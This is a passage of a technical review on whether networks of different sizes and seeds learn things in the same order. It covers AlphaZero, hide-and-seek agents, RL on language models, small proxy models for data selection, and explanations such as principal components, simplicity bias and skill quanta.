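In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros compared AlphaZero agents of many sizes on four board games. In Connect Four, agents of every size predicted results best in the most common positions and gradually worse in rarer ones. The common positions come early in the game and take a conventional solver longest to work out, so accuracy depended more on how common a position was than on how hard it was. Neumann and Gros tested the agents after training, so the result shows which positions the networks predict best, but it doesn't show when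 they learned each one.

In Oware and checkers, playing strength rose with agent size and then fell, so the trend among smaller agents did not predict how well the largest would play. Many different matches end in the same few positions, which makes some late positions unusually common. The largest agents got better at predicting these but worse at the early positions, which matter more.

### Hide-and-seek

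Chess and Hex agents have fixed rules to learn, but in some games the main difficulty is countering the opponent's latest strategy. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) trained one to three hiders against one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps. Hiders scored +1 at each moment when no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and seekers scored the reverse. The agents got no reward for touching objects but learned to use them in six stages.

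| Stage | New strategy | Episodes played |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | From early on |
| 2 | Hiders build forts from boxes | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to jump into the forts | About 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders lock the ramps far away | About 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the fort | About 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Later |

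These timings are rough. Baker and colleagues also give 132 million episodes for stage 4 with the same default settings. They plot three seeds against a single set of six stages but don't list when each seed reached each stage.

Much of this order follows from the game. Seekers gain little from climbing ramps until hiders build forts, and hiders have no reason to lock ramps until seekers use them. Agreement between seeds is therefore less surprising here than in image classification, where nothing in the task requires a network to learn one picture before another. Runs can differ more in how long a stage takes, whether it appears and what form it takes.

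Batch size affected whether the agents got through the stages. The default batch had 64,000 short pieces of play. With 32,000, the agents needed only slightly different amounts of play to reach stage 4. With 16,000 or 8,000, OpenAI's *Emergent tool use* reports that they did not reach it within the allotted number of episodes, though they might have done so later. A low-compute trial with batches that small would therefore have missed stages 4 to 6. Induction heads, by contrast, still form with small batches, after more training steps but less text.

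The environment also affected what the agents learned. All six stages appeared even with one agent per team and fixed box shapes, as long as the walls and starting positions were random. Without walls, larger teams reached four stages and single agents only two. In some of these simpler settings, the hiders carried boxes as shields instead of building forts. In another version, where agents could not lock ramps, the first four stages came in the same order, but the hiders defended themselves by pulling the ramp into their shelter.

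Agents did not keep every earlier ability as they reached later stages. When Baker and colleagues tested how well agents kept track of hidden boxes, those from stage 1 did much better than those from later stages.

### How many runs there are

Researchers have repeated these experiments far less often than the training of small language models, where studies have used dozens or hundreds of seeds.

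| Experiment | Separate training runs |
|---|---|
| McGrath and colleagues, probes | 2 |
| McGrath and colleagues, concept weights and first moves | 3 |
| McGrath and colleagues, replies in the Ruy Lopez | 4 |
| McGrath and colleagues, Kramnik's assessment | 1 |
| Lovering and colleagues, Hex | 1 for each of 4 network shapes |
| Baker and colleagues, main hide-and-seek experiment | 3 |

The Hex study also reports three seeds, but for the probes and test boards, not for the agent's training. Three runs are enough to notice a very consistent order but not to rule out exceptions.

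### Language models trained with checkable rewards

Reinforcement learning on language models has a similar feedback loop. The model writes answers, a program checks them, and training makes the ones that pass more likely. The model's current abilities therefore influence which answers it learns from.

One way to isolate this effect is to train the same model on answers that it didn't write. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) did this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Solutions have different structures. For example, (a + b) × (c + d) is balanced, while a + (b × (c + d)) leans to the right. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on prepared solutions mastered the four-number structures in exactly the opposite order from the model trained with reinforcement learning, but the order for five numbers was similar. The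 model trained on prepared solutions rarely mastered the four-number structures at the original threshold, so the researchers lowered its threshold to 50%, which may partly explain the reversal.

The broad phases look more alike across different pretrained models. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) followed eight models, including versions of Qwen, Llama and MiMo. They typically became more reliable at individual steps, such as calculations, before they began to explore different overall strategies, though the two phases overlap. Because the paper compares different models, it doesn't measure how much the seed matters.

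*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) gives a little evidence on seeds from a repeat run. The two runs, both trained on mathematics and chat, ended within 2.1 points of each other on every benchmark but one, where they differed by 4 points. Early scores varied much more across runs with different training data and rewards. After one epoch, scores on HumanEval, a programming test, ranged from 7.3% to 73.2%, mostly because some runs had learned the expected answer format sooner. By the fifth epoch, most runs had similar programming scores. A learning order based on the first epoch would have placed programming early in some runs and late in others, mainly because of formatting.

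## Using small models to rank data for large ones

Developers already use small models to choose training data for large ones. Training a large model on each of ten candidate datasets would cost ten times as much as training it on one, so they train a small model, known as a proxy, on each dataset and choose the dataset that produces the best proxy. According to *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026), many of these methods assume that a data mixture close to the best for the proxy will also be close to the best for the large model.

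Image classifiers of different sizes learn pictures in similar orders, which makes this assumption plausible. But a proxy may have to match the large model in any of three ways, depending on its use:

- Difficulty: which examples the model learns late or gets wrong.
- Influence: how a change in the training data alters the model's predictions on other examples.
- Dataset ranking: which of several whole datasets produces the better model.

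Small and large models can agree on which examples are hard, which examples are useful, or which datasets are better, but agreement on one doesn't guarantee agreement on the others. A mislabelled photograph may be hard for both models without being useful for training either. A proxy can also score many single examples wrongly yet rank two datasets correctly, because its errors partly cancel out across each dataset.

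### Selection via proxy

The idea predates deep learning. In 1994, Lewis and Catlett used a classifier that needed little computation to choose training examples for one that needed more. *Selection via Proxy* (Coleman, Yeh and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to neural networks. Its smallest proxy, ResNet20, trained on CIFAR-10 in 26 minutes and had an error rate of 7.6%. ResNet164, one of its large models, took about four hours and had an error rate of about 5.1%.

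After ResNet20 was trained on all the images, the half it forgot most often was enough to train ResNet164 about as well as the full set. The whole procedure, including training ResNet20, took 2 hours and 20 minutes, about 1.6 times faster than training ResNet164 on the full set. Rankings from ResNets of different depths correlated about as well as rankings from repeat runs of one ResNet, so using a smaller network added little disagreement beyond what a new seed would.

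The savings were larger in active learning, where a model picks which unlabeled examples people should label. On Amazon reviews, a very simple text classifier chose examples for a 29-layer network up to 41.9 times as fast as the network could choose them itself, without significantly raising the network's final error.

The method failed on two other datasets. On ImageNet, Coleman and colleagues couldn't remove a substantial share of the pictures without raising the error, and on reviews with five possible star ratings, the selected examples were no better than random ones. Selections by the large networks failed too, so even a proxy that reproduced their rankings perfectly wouldn't have helped.

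### Do small and large language models find the same text hard?

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Superfiltering*, tested this on instruction data, which pairs requests with suitable responses. They scored each pair by how little the instruction helps a model predict the response:

difficulty = perplexity of the response after the instruction / perplexity of the response alone

If a response has a perplexity of 12 alone and 3 after the instruction, the difficulty is 0.25. If the instruction only lowers the perplexity to 10.8, the difficulty is 0.9.

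On three datasets, the rank correlation between scores from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and Llama 2 (7 billion) was 0.68 to 0.80. But the hardest 5% according to GPT-2 overlapped with the hardest 5% according to Llama 2 by only 24% to 42%. The overlap can be low even when the correlation across the whole dataset is high, because selection uses only one end of the ranking, where small differences in score decide which examples are included. If the scores were normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.68 would give an overlap of about 39%.

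The low overlap did little harm. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on the 5% that GPT-2 had picked, and GPT-4, as judge, preferred its answers overall to those of a model fine-tuned on all the data. On one dataset, the 5% that Llama 2 had picked also beat the full data. Many different subsets may be about equally good, in which case a proxy doesn't need to pick the same one as the large model.

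### SmallToLarge

Difficulty scores reduce an example's history to one number. Yang, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *SmallToLarge (S2L)*, use the whole loss curve:

1. Fine-tune a small model on the data, and record its loss on every example at regular intervals. Each example then has a list of losses, such as 3.1, 2.0, 1.2, 1.1.
2. Group examples with similar lists. Yang and colleagues used 100 clusters.
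3. Draw the same number of examples at random from each cluster. If a cluster is too small, take all of it and share the remaining places among the larger clusters.
4. Fine-tune the large model on the selected examples.

Suppose S2L is selecting 90 examples from three clusters of 10, 60 and 200. An equal share would be 30 per cluster, but the smallest has only 10, so the method takes all of those and 40 from each of the others. A random sample would contain about 3, 20 and 67. S2L therefore favours unusual examples over common ones, whether they are easy or hard.

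Yang and colleagues tested the method on MathInstruct, a set of 262,040 mathematics problems with solutions. They used a 70-million-parameter Pythia as the proxy to select 30,000 problems (11%) for a 410-million-parameter Pythia, which did better when trained on these than on the full set. They also used the same proxy to select 50,000 problems for Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter Microsoft model from a different family.

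| Data used to fine-tune Phi-2 | Accuracy on MATH, a hard test | Average over six tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 38.5% |
| 50,000 random problems | 30.1% | 54.1% |
| 50,000 problems selected by S2L | 32.6% | 57.3% |
| All 262,040 problems | 32.6% | 57.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from fine-tuning on mathematics, however the problems are chosen. Random selection raises the average by 15.6 points, and S2L adds another 3.2. These runs had equal numbers of training steps, so S2L reduced the data needed but not the computation on the large model. Phi-2 saw each selected problem about 16 times instead of three.

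Yang and colleagues halved the training time by selecting half the problems and keeping the number of epochs fixed. Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, averaged 65.4%, compared with 65.2% when trained on the full data. Llama 2 7B averaged 48.2%, compared with 50.4%. Its whole shortfall came from a test on simultaneous equations, where it scored 31.9% instead of 50.2%, so a model can average well even when the selection has damaged one of its skills.

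Yang and colleagues also prove that examples with similar loss curves in the proxy have similar gradients in the large model, and so push its weights in similar directions. The proof assumes that each example's loss curve is similar in both models, so it isn't evidence for that similarity. S2L may only need examples that improve together in the proxy to also improve together in the large model, even if they improve early in the proxy and late in the large model. Yang and colleagues show clusters whose loss curves stay close to one another in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, even where the trend differs from the proxy's. The success of S2L is therefore better evidence that small and large models group examples alike than that they learn them in the same order.

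### Does data influence small and large models alike?

In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested directly whether training data influences small and large models in the same way. They trained language models of several sizes on ten collections of text and measured each model's loss on six test sets. If data affects all sizes alike, the collections that give a small model a low loss on a test set should also give a large model a low loss on it.

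Losses from a 57-million-parameter proxy correlated highly with those from a 760-million-parameter model, which took 175 times as much computation to train. A 40-million-parameter proxy, trained with 1/370 of the large model's computation, still matched it well on four tests, but not on SQuAD (questions about short passages) or TriviaQA (trivia questions). Some of the ten collections came from a single source, such as Wikipedia. Such collections differ greatly from one another, so these correlations may overstate how well a proxy could compare two similar collections.

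On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, small proxy models did no better than guessing, but their losses still tracked the large model's. Better data can make the right answer more probable without making it the most probable option, which changes the loss but not the accuracy. Agreement on individual test items was also high for most of HellaSwag, but lower for SQuAD.

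Khaddaj and colleagues then estimated the influence of individual training pictures on image classifiers. Their method gives each training picture i a weight τᵢ for a given test picture and predicts

loss on the test picture = Σ τᵢ, summed over the training pictures used

To check the weights, Khaddaj and colleagues trained the largest network on random subsets of the data and compared its losses with those the weights predicted. On ImageNet, the average rank correlation was 0.21 for weights estimated on the largest network itself and 0.19 for weights estimated on a network 1,000 times smaller. The smaller network did almost as well, but both correlations are low. The researchers attribute this partly to the estimation method and partly to randomness in training.

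Every proxy tested beat random selection when its influence estimates were used to choose pretraining data for the 760-million-parameter model, but the benefit began to shrink once the proxy's compute fell to about a quarter of the large model's. A proxy can therefore be large enough to compare very different collections but too small to pick the best individual documents.

### How often do small runs pick the better dataset?

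Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how often small runs lead to the right choice of dataset in *DataDecide*. They prepared 25 pretraining datasets by mixing, filtering and removing duplicates from public collections. On each, they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds per size, for a total of 1,050 models. The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, and for each pair they checked whether the dataset that was better for a small model was also better for the 1-billion-parameter models, averaged over seeds.

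Results from 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted which of two datasets would be better for a 1-billion-parameter model in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Training the smaller model takes only about 2% as much computation, because it has fewer parameters and trains on fewer tokens. The roughly 60 wrong predictions matter less where the two datasets were nearly equal. Some probably were, since the standard deviation across repeat runs of a 1-billion-parameter model was as high as 2 percentage points.

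The success rate varied greatly between tests. Tiny models were enough to predict results on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, while HellaSwag required much larger ones. On programming tests, small models almost always fail, so their accuracy gave no useful ranking. Ranking the datasets by the probability the small models gave to correct answers raised the success rate to about 80%. This didn't work for two mathematics tests, where small models predicted the larger models' probabilities well but not their accuracy.

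Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of using scaling laws to extrapolate from several small sizes. None made better decisions for the same computation than ranking the datasets at one small size. Extrapolation should do better when one dataset is better for small models and another for large ones, but in practice such reversals are hard to tell apart from noise.

### How the learning rate can reverse a ranking

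*DataDecide* used the same training settings for every dataset at a given size. Wang, Wu and colleagues argue in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) that this is the wrong comparison, because developers tune the settings of a large run to its data. On their view, the best dataset is the one that performs best when the settings are tuned to it.

At one ordinary learning rate, a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 trained on DCLM, a public web dataset, was better than one trained on a version of DCLM with more duplicates removed. At a slightly higher learning rate, the ranking reversed.

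A single training step shows how this can happen. With learning rate η, the change in loss on the validation text is approximately

change in loss ≈ −aη + ½bη²

Here a measures how well the training data's gradient lines up with the validation text's, and b measures how sharply the loss curves along that direction. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that dataset A has a = 4 and b = 6, and dataset B has a = 3 and b = 1. At η = 0.1, the loss falls by 0.37 with A and 0.295 with B, so A is better. At η = 0.6, it falls by 1.32 with A and 1.62 with B, so B is better. The order reverses at η = 0.4.

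Wang and colleagues therefore propose training proxies with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, so that the squared term hardly matters. They compared small proxies with larger models on 23 datasets, tuning the larger models' settings separately for each dataset, which took more than 20,000 training runs in total. The rank correlation between proxies and a larger GPT-2 was below 0.75 at standard learning rates, but rose above 0.92 at low rates for three families of proxy. If the scores were normally distributed, those correlations would mean that the proxies ranked about 78% and 88% of dataset pairs correctly, so proxies trained at standard rates did about as well as those in *DataDecide*.

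At such a low learning rate, the proxy learns much less, and Wang and colleagues explain that its loss then mainly reflects how closely the training data resembles the validation text. The ranking therefore depends heavily on the choice of validation text. If that text contains little mathematics, the ranking may undervalue a dataset that would help a large model learn mathematics. The largest models in the experiment had 1 billion parameters and were not trained on any text twice, so it is unclear whether the rule holds for much larger models or for repeated data.

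### Using a small model's path to steer a large one

The methods described so far use a small model to choose data before the large model's training begins. *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control* (Choi, Sung and colleagues, 2026) instead uses one to decide what the large model should train on at each stage. The goal is for a model to reach a set level, or floor, on each of several skills with as little training as possible. The skill furthest below its floor is the bottleneck, since training can't stop until that skill reaches its floor.

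Their controller, LogFloor, works in rounds:

1. Give each skill a score equal to its loss before training divided by its current loss. A score of 3 means that the loss has fallen to a third.
2. Calculate each skill's deficit, which is its floor minus its score, or zero if it has reached the floor.
3. Make each skill's share of the next round's data proportional to exp(deficit / η), where η is a constant that controls how strongly the largest deficit dominates. Limits on each share and some smoothing between rounds prevent abrupt changes.
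4. Stop when every deficit is zero.

With floors of 3, scores of 3.1, 2.5 and 1.5 give deficits of 0, 0.5 and 1.5. If η is 0.5, the shares before smoothing are about 4%, 11% and 84%.

Choi and colleagues used five kinds of question from bAbI, a set of simple artificial reasoning tasks, as the skills. They ran LogFloor on a pretrained 70-million-parameter Pythia and saved the sequence of shares. They then trained the 12-billion-parameter Pythia on equal shares of the five skills for three rounds, found the stage of the small model's training that these rounds most resembled, and followed the saved sequence from there.

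| Training of the 12-billion-parameter model | Runs that reached every floor | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares throughout | 8 of 8 | 0% |
| LogFloor run on the large model itself | 8 of 8 | 39.4% |
| The small model's sequence, after three rounds | 8 of 8 | 39.4% |

Including the small model's run, the saving was 37.6%. The tokens saved are totals over eight runs. The average saving per run was 30.9%, with a 95% interval from 4.6% to 50.9%, so its size is still very uncertain after eight runs.

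A second experiment tested whether the order mattered or only the overall mixture. The skills were five groups of MMLU subjects, such as mathematics and history, and all eight 12-billion-parameter runs followed one small model's sequence from the start. Compared with equal shares, the sequence reduced the number of training rounds by 60.3%, while using its average mixture throughout reduced it by 10.3% and running it backwards by 6.0%. With the rounds shuffled at random, two of the eight runs never reached every floor. Most of the benefit therefore came from the order. Choi and colleagues picked this small-model run before training any of the large models. Sequences from two other seeds also worked in every run, but their savings can't be compared in the same way because some of their altered versions failed to reach the floors.

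This is an unusually direct test of whether a small model's order is useful to a large one, because it changes the large model's training instead of only observing it. But it doesn't test the order in which models learn from ordinary text, because LogFloor repeatedly shifts data towards whichever skills are lagging. The saved sequence therefore records which skills needed extra data and when. Choi and colleagues report little gain at the earliest stages of pretraining. The runs were also very short, at about 100,000 tokens each with equal shares, compared with 300 billion in Pythia's pretraining.

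In the first experiment, LogFloor saved just as much when it ran directly on the large model, so a developer may not need the small model. Using the small model's sequence avoids testing the large model after every round, which matters most if testing takes a lot of compute. On the MMLU subjects, the sequence saved more rounds than running LogFloor on the large model (60.3% against 33.6%), but a version with the three-round matching step saved only 31.0%.

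### When a small model is a poor guide

A proxy can't rank examples that are all far too hard for it. Suppose a small model never learns either geometry proofs or long programming problems, so its loss stays high and nearly flat on both. S2L could put them in one cluster and select only one cluster's share of examples from them, even though a large model would learn the two kinds at different times and benefit from both. Forecasts of the loss at which a large model will learn a skill have the same limitation.

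Low accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that a proxy has reached this point, as Khaddaj and colleagues' results on HellaSwag show. Proxies become unreliable when their loss is uninformative too. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) found that results on reasoning tests are much noisier in smaller models and sometimes point in the wrong direction. In *When Less is More* (2023), selecting pretraining data by its perplexity in a 52-billion-parameter model gave a 2.2% better final perplexity than using a 124-million-parameter model.

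Even a correct difficulty ranking doesn't determine whether a model should train on the easy or the hard examples. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, collected several solutions to each of about 12,000 mathematics problems from two stronger models. They fine-tuned one version of each smaller model on the solutions to which it had assigned the highest probability and another on those to which it had assigned the lowest, then compared the two versions on ten tests. After one epoch, training on the high-probability solutions gave better results for almost every model and test. The table shows the results after five epochs.

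| Model size | Tests where probable solutions were better | Tests where improbable solutions were better | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 billion | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 billion | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 billion | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 8 billion | 1 | 9 | 0 |

A developer who tested both choices on the 1.5-billion-parameter model would have picked the worse one for the 8-billion-parameter model. Size may not fully explain this, because the models also came from different generations of Qwen and the 7-billion-parameter one specialized in mathematics. Many of the differences on the 8-billion-parameter model were only a point or two, and each score was the best of 20 checkpoints. Still, the reversal between one epoch and five happened within the same models, so the length of training matters too.

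An example may also be hard for both small and large models because it contains a mistake. *Smaller Language Models are capable of selecting Instruction-Tuning Training Data* (2024) found that difficulty transfers between models with 1 billion and 13 billion parameters, but that noisy examples were common in some of the groups its difficulty measure produced.

Proxies from the large model's own family tend to be more reliable. In *SPICE* (2026), small Qwen models chose fine-tuning data that matched or beat the full dataset for models with more than 70 billion parameters, but Llama 2 7B chose worse data for Qwen2 7B than Qwen2 7B chose for itself. *Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples* (2026) suggests that the scores of individual examples fail to transfer between families. Examples selected with Qwen models gave Llama 3.2 3B no significant gain, but the gain was clear when the researchers kept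 the proportions of each kind of data and rescored the individual examples with Llama.

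## Why different networks would learn in the same order

If two networks that start from different random weights learn things in the same order, the order must come from something they share, such as the data, gradient descent or the general design of networks. Researchers have proposed that networks first learn the strongest patterns of variation in the data, the simplest functions that fit it, the skills it requires most often, or the skills that other skills build on. Anyone who uses a small model to predict a large one needs to know which explanation is right, because each implies that different changes to training would alter the order.

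### Strong directions in the data

The clearest case is a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. We can describe the inputs by their principal components, which are uncorrelated directions of variation ranked from the strongest to the weakest. In photographs, a strong direction might be overall brightness and a weak one some fine detail. Let λ be the strength of a direction (the average squared size of the data along it), and let e be the gap between the model's weight for that direction and the best weight. With a squared-error penalty,

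loss = ½ Σ λe² + constant

The gradient for each weight is λe, so a training step with learning rate η turns e into (1 − ηλ)e. After n small steps, the gap has shrunk by a factor of about exp(−ηλn). Writing t for η × n gives

error at time t = starting error × exp(−λt)

The table shows how long the error takes to fall to 5% of its usual starting value, and how long it takes if a different seed doubles the starting error.

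| Strength λ | Usual time | Time with double the starting error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 0.25 | 12.0 | 14.8 |

Doubling the error adds 0.69/λ to each time. The order of the three directions stays the same, even if the seed doubles the error for only one of them. But if two directions have strengths of 1 and 0.95, the model usually learns them at times 3.00 and 3.15. Doubling the first one's error delays it to 3.69, so the model learns the second one first. Doubling one direction's error can change the order of two directions only if their strengths are within about 23% of each other. Different seeds should therefore produce the same order except among directions with similar strengths.

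*Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models* (Hacohen and Weinshall, 2021) extends this to deep linear networks, which have several layers but no non-linear operations. If the layers are wide, the error along each direction shrinks early in training by a factor of about 1 − ηλL per step, where L is the number of layers. Extra layers speed up learning along every direction by the same factor, so depth doesn't change the order. The strengths depend only on the pictures, not on their labels.

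Hacohen and Weinshall found that ordinary image classifiers, which are non-linear, learn pictures in an order that correlates at 0.85 with that of linear networks. For photographs of cats and dogs, they also counted how many of the strongest directions a linear classifier needs to label each picture correctly. The non-linear networks learned a picture earlier when the linear classifier needed fewer directions (correlation −0.93).

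A more direct test is to whiten the data, which means rescaling it so that every direction is equally strong. This should remove any learning order that comes from differences in strength. In linear networks, whitening sharply reduced the correlation in learning order between two groups of networks. In VGG-19 networks trained on CIFAR-10, it roughly halved the correlation among the fifth of pictures that the networks learned fastest, but had much less effect over the whole dataset. Differences in strength therefore seem to explain a good part of the early order but little of the later order. Whitening also amplifies weak directions, which in photographs may be mostly noise, so some of the drop among the fastest-learned pictures could come from the pictures being harder to learn.

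This account helps explain why Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall found no shared order with shuffled labels, while Pliushch and colleagues found one. Pliushch and colleagues expected agreement because earlier work had found that networks' weights align with the principal components even when the labels are random. But random labels aren't tied to the strong directions, so a network also needs many weak ones to fit them, and seeds are more likely to disagree on the order of the weak ones. The shared order would then be faint, which is compatible with both teams' measurements.

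It also fits the experiment in which networks learned pictures of random noise in unrelated orders. In that data, one direction separates the two classes and thousands of others are about equally strong.

### Simple functions and simple statistics

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, tested whether non-linear networks begin by behaving like linear ones. They measured how much of a network's success a linear classifier explains:

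explained part = I(network; label) − I(network; label, given the linear classifier)

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If the network's answers give no further information about the labels once we know the linear classifier's answers, the second term is zero and the linear classifier explains all of the network's performance.

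When the network had matched the linear classifier's accuracy at telling the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five, the linear classifier explained 80% of the network's success. A random classifier with the same accuracy would have explained 31%. Convolutional networks with two, four and six layers explained successive later stages of an 18-layer network's training, though the stages were less distinct for the deeper convolutional networks.

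Nakkiran and colleagues leave the right measure of simplicity open and suggest it may depend on the data, the architecture and even the starting weights. That is a weakness, because without a measure fixed in advance, one can call anything a network learns early "simple".

The order of a statistic is one measure of complexity that doesn't depend on the network. For pictures, first-order statistics include the average brightness of each pixel, and second-order statistics describe how pairs of pixels vary together. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, edited pictures from one class so that these statistics matched another class. After about 1,000 training steps, ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, labelled over 40% of the edited pictures as the new class. Random guessing would choose that label 10% of the time, and a network that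 relied on the visible object would choose it even less often.

They also generated pictures with the right low-order statistics but otherwise as random as possible. Accuracy on pictures with only the right first-order statistics peaked earlier and lower than accuracy on pictures that also had the right second-order statistics. Both usually fell later as the networks came to rely on more complex patterns. Model size made very little difference to these curves.

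The same idea applies to text. Belrose and colleagues prove that n-gram frequencies are the equivalent of these statistics for sequences of tokens, so learning word frequencies before longer n-grams is another case of learning low-order statistics first. Pythia models reached their lowest early loss on text generated from word frequencies before they did so on text generated from word pairs. The random seed had very little effect. A much longer learning-rate warm-up in two small models didn't consistently change the shape of the loss curves either, so the warm-up probably doesn't cause this order, though it could still shift the timing.

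A third definition depends on the architecture. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, call a function simple if a network needs few units to compute it. A unit is a neuron in a fully connected layer, a filter in a convolutional layer and an attention head in an attention layer. Training from small weights can then go as follows:

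1. The network begins near a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some directions.
2. One unit's worth of structure grows, and the loss drops quickly.
3. The network reaches the best solution that one unit can provide. For a larger network this is another saddle, so the loss levels off.
4. A second unit's worth of structure grows, and so on.

What grows first depends on the type of layer. In linear layers, the data decides it, through how strongly each input direction correlates with the correct output. In simplified attention layers, small differences in the starting weights are amplified. The simplest equation of this kind is

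growth rate of v = v², which gives v(t) = 1 / (1/v(0) − t)

Suppose two heads start at 0.010 and 0.008. At time 99, the first has reached 1 and the second only 0.038, so the ratio between them has grown from 1.25 to about 26. The seed therefore strongly influences which head grows first. This may partly explain why Pythia models with different seeds have similar learning curves but rely on different attention heads.

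In simulations, adding heads shortened the plateaus in these attention layers, because with more heads the largest random starting values are closer together. Adding units to linear networks had little effect on their plateaus. Making all the data's strengths equal removed the later plateaus in linear networks but only shortened those in attention layers.

The theory of how training moves between saddles covers only two-layer networks, and networks that use the tanh function probably don't move from saddle to saddle in general. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) extends part of the theory to deeper networks. In the best direction for leaving the first saddle, the strongest component of layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other, so it is at least twice as large in layer 16.

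A preference for simple functions can also keep a network from learning more complex features. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes datasets in which several features each predict the label perfectly. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all relied on the simplest feature. Scrambling that feature reduced their accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the others did not lower it. So different architectures can learn the same feature first and never learn the others.

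### Frequent skills

A direction can be strong because it appears often in the data. Suppose a linear model sees one word at a time and has one input for each word, which is 1 when the word is present and 0 otherwise. The strength of a word's direction is then the word's frequency p. The error for that word shrinks as exp(−pt) over training time t, so its learning time is proportional to 1/p.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, apply the same rule to skills. They suppose that what a model learns comes in separate pieces, called quanta, which it either has or lacks. A quantum might be a fact or a small algorithm. Models learn the most useful quanta first, and the frequency with which the kth quantum is needed follows a power law:

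p(k) ∝ k^(−(α+1))

If each quantum, or skill, lowers the loss by the same amount wherever predicting the text requires it, the loss a model could still remove after learning n quanta is proportional to n^(−α). The total loss falls smoothly even though the model learns each skill abruptly.

With α = 0.4, the value in their main test, the learning times relative to the most common quantum are:

| Rank of the quantum | Relative learning time |
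|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 25 |
| 100 | 631 |
| 101 | 640 |

The second quantum takes 2.6 times as long to learn as the first, but the 101st takes only 1.4% longer than the 100th. If changing the seed causes small random variations in learning time, networks should learn the most common skills in the same order but often swap rarer skills that are next to each other in the order. This would help explain why difficulty scores vary more from run to run for harder pictures, and why later arithmetic problems moved more when the data mixture changed.

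In the test, small networks had to solve 500 versions of a puzzle. In each version, they had to determine whether the sum of three particular digits, out of 100 binary digits, was odd or even. All the versions were equally complex, but some were much more common. The networks learned each version abruptly, roughly from most to least common. Results were noisier when Michaud and colleagues varied network size than when they varied the amount of data, possibly because the starting weights affected which versions a network learned.

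The pattern is less clear in natural text, where the Pythia models' loss on most tokens improves at several model sizes rather than dropping at one. If the hypothesis is right, most tokens must depend on several quanta. Michaud and colleagues tried to find the quanta by grouping tokens with similar gradients. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, while their theory predicts −1.08. The uncertainty is at least 0.2, so this is only weak support. They think their riskiest assumption is probably that everything models learn is discrete. They also treat quanta as independent and ignore that larger networks learn more from each example.

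A developer who knew only how often each skill is needed could predict the order in which networks learn the skills and still be wrong about when they learn each one. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares the quanta model with a "Domino" model, in which one skill starts to develop when the previous one is complete. If the k-th most common skill has frequency p(k) ∝ k^(−α), with α above 1, the quanta model implies that loss falls as a power law with a larger exponent for model size than for training steps. The Domino model makes the two exponents equal, which seems closer to published scaling laws.

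### Skills that depend on other skills

*Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) represents dependencies between skills as a graph. An arrow runs from skill A to skill B if a model needs no more data in total to learn B from an equal mixture of A and B data than from B data alone. This means that replacing half of the B examples with A examples doesn't slow the learning of B.

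One of their tests uses chains of statements such as "r = 1, y = not r, b = not y", where finding b requires finding r and y. A 125-million-parameter model learned to find the third variable in 35.9% fewer steps when it trained on a mixture of the first three variables than when it trained only on the third. A model learned the units digit of three-digit sums in 32% fewer steps when half of its training was on the tens digit, even though the units digit doesn't depend on the tens digit. This agrees with the finding that small transformers learn addition from left to right.

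Whether a graph shows any structure depends on how one divides the data. When Chen and colleagues grouped the instructions in the Alpaca dataset by type, 97.4% of the possible arrows were present. When they grouped legal texts by source, only 3.9% were. Grouping a third dataset by task category gave 42.7%. A nearly full graph implies no particular order, because most arrows run both ways. Skills can also appear in any order if the graph is nearly empty.

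An arrow also shows only that one skill helps with another, not that the model must learn the helpful skill first. Supporting the stronger claim requires a test like the one in *Shattered Compositionality*, where models that couldn't learn the thousands digit never learned the lower digits.

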